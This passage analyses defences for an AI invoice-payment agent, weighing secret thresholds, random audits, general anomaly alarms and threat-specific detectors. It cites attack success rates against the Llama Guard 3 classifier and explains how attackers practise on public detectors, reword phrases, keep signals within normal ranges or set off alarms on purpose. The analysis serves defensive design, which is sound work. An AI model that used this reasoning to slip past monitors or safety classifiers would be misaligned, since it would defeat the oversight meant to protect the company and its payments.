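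Keeping thresholds secret is the weakest remedy. Zhang and colleagues' attacks on Llama Guard 3 succeeded 92 percent of the time on average with access to its parameters, and still 74 percent of the time without it. Strings developed on Llama Guard 3 also worked 65.8 percent of the time on its predecessor, but only 0.7 percent of the time on GPT-4o. A secret threshold therefore gives little protection if the detector is public, because attackers can practise on it. An attacker can also learn from experience which invoices the company pays and which it holds.

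Random checks don't depend on secrecy. If clerks verify a random 1 percent of payments, an attacker can't avoid selection by looking normal or trigger it by looking strange. But this gives little protection, since a thief who makes 20 fraudulent payments has only an 18 percent chance of having any of them checked.

### Whether general alarms are harder to evade

A general alarm should be harder to evade than one for a specific threat. Someone who knows that a filter checks for a particular phrase can reword it, but to avoid a general alarm, a thief has to keep the account number, timing, delivery record and agent's behaviour all within their usual ranges. However, some attacks don't disturb any of these measurements.

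Experiments give the argument little support. The ten detectors in the 2017 study looked for general signs of manipulation, and attackers could remove those signs. Tramèr's theorem also weakens the hope that raising an alarm is much easier than finding the right answer. But most of this evidence comes from image classifiers, and no one seems to have directly compared a general alarm with a threat-specific one on the same agent, against attackers who know how each works.

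Specific detectors can work very well against tricks that attackers reuse. Fetterman found the same misleading comment, word for word, in nine more malicious scripts from at least four actors. A simple text search would catch every copy but miss a rewritten version.

General alarms are probably easier to set off on purpose, because a saboteur can trigger one with almost anything unusual, while a specific detector responds only to something that resembles the threat it was built for. The invoice agent could use its general alarm for short, narrow holds, and stop all payments only after a specific finding or confirmation from a second source.
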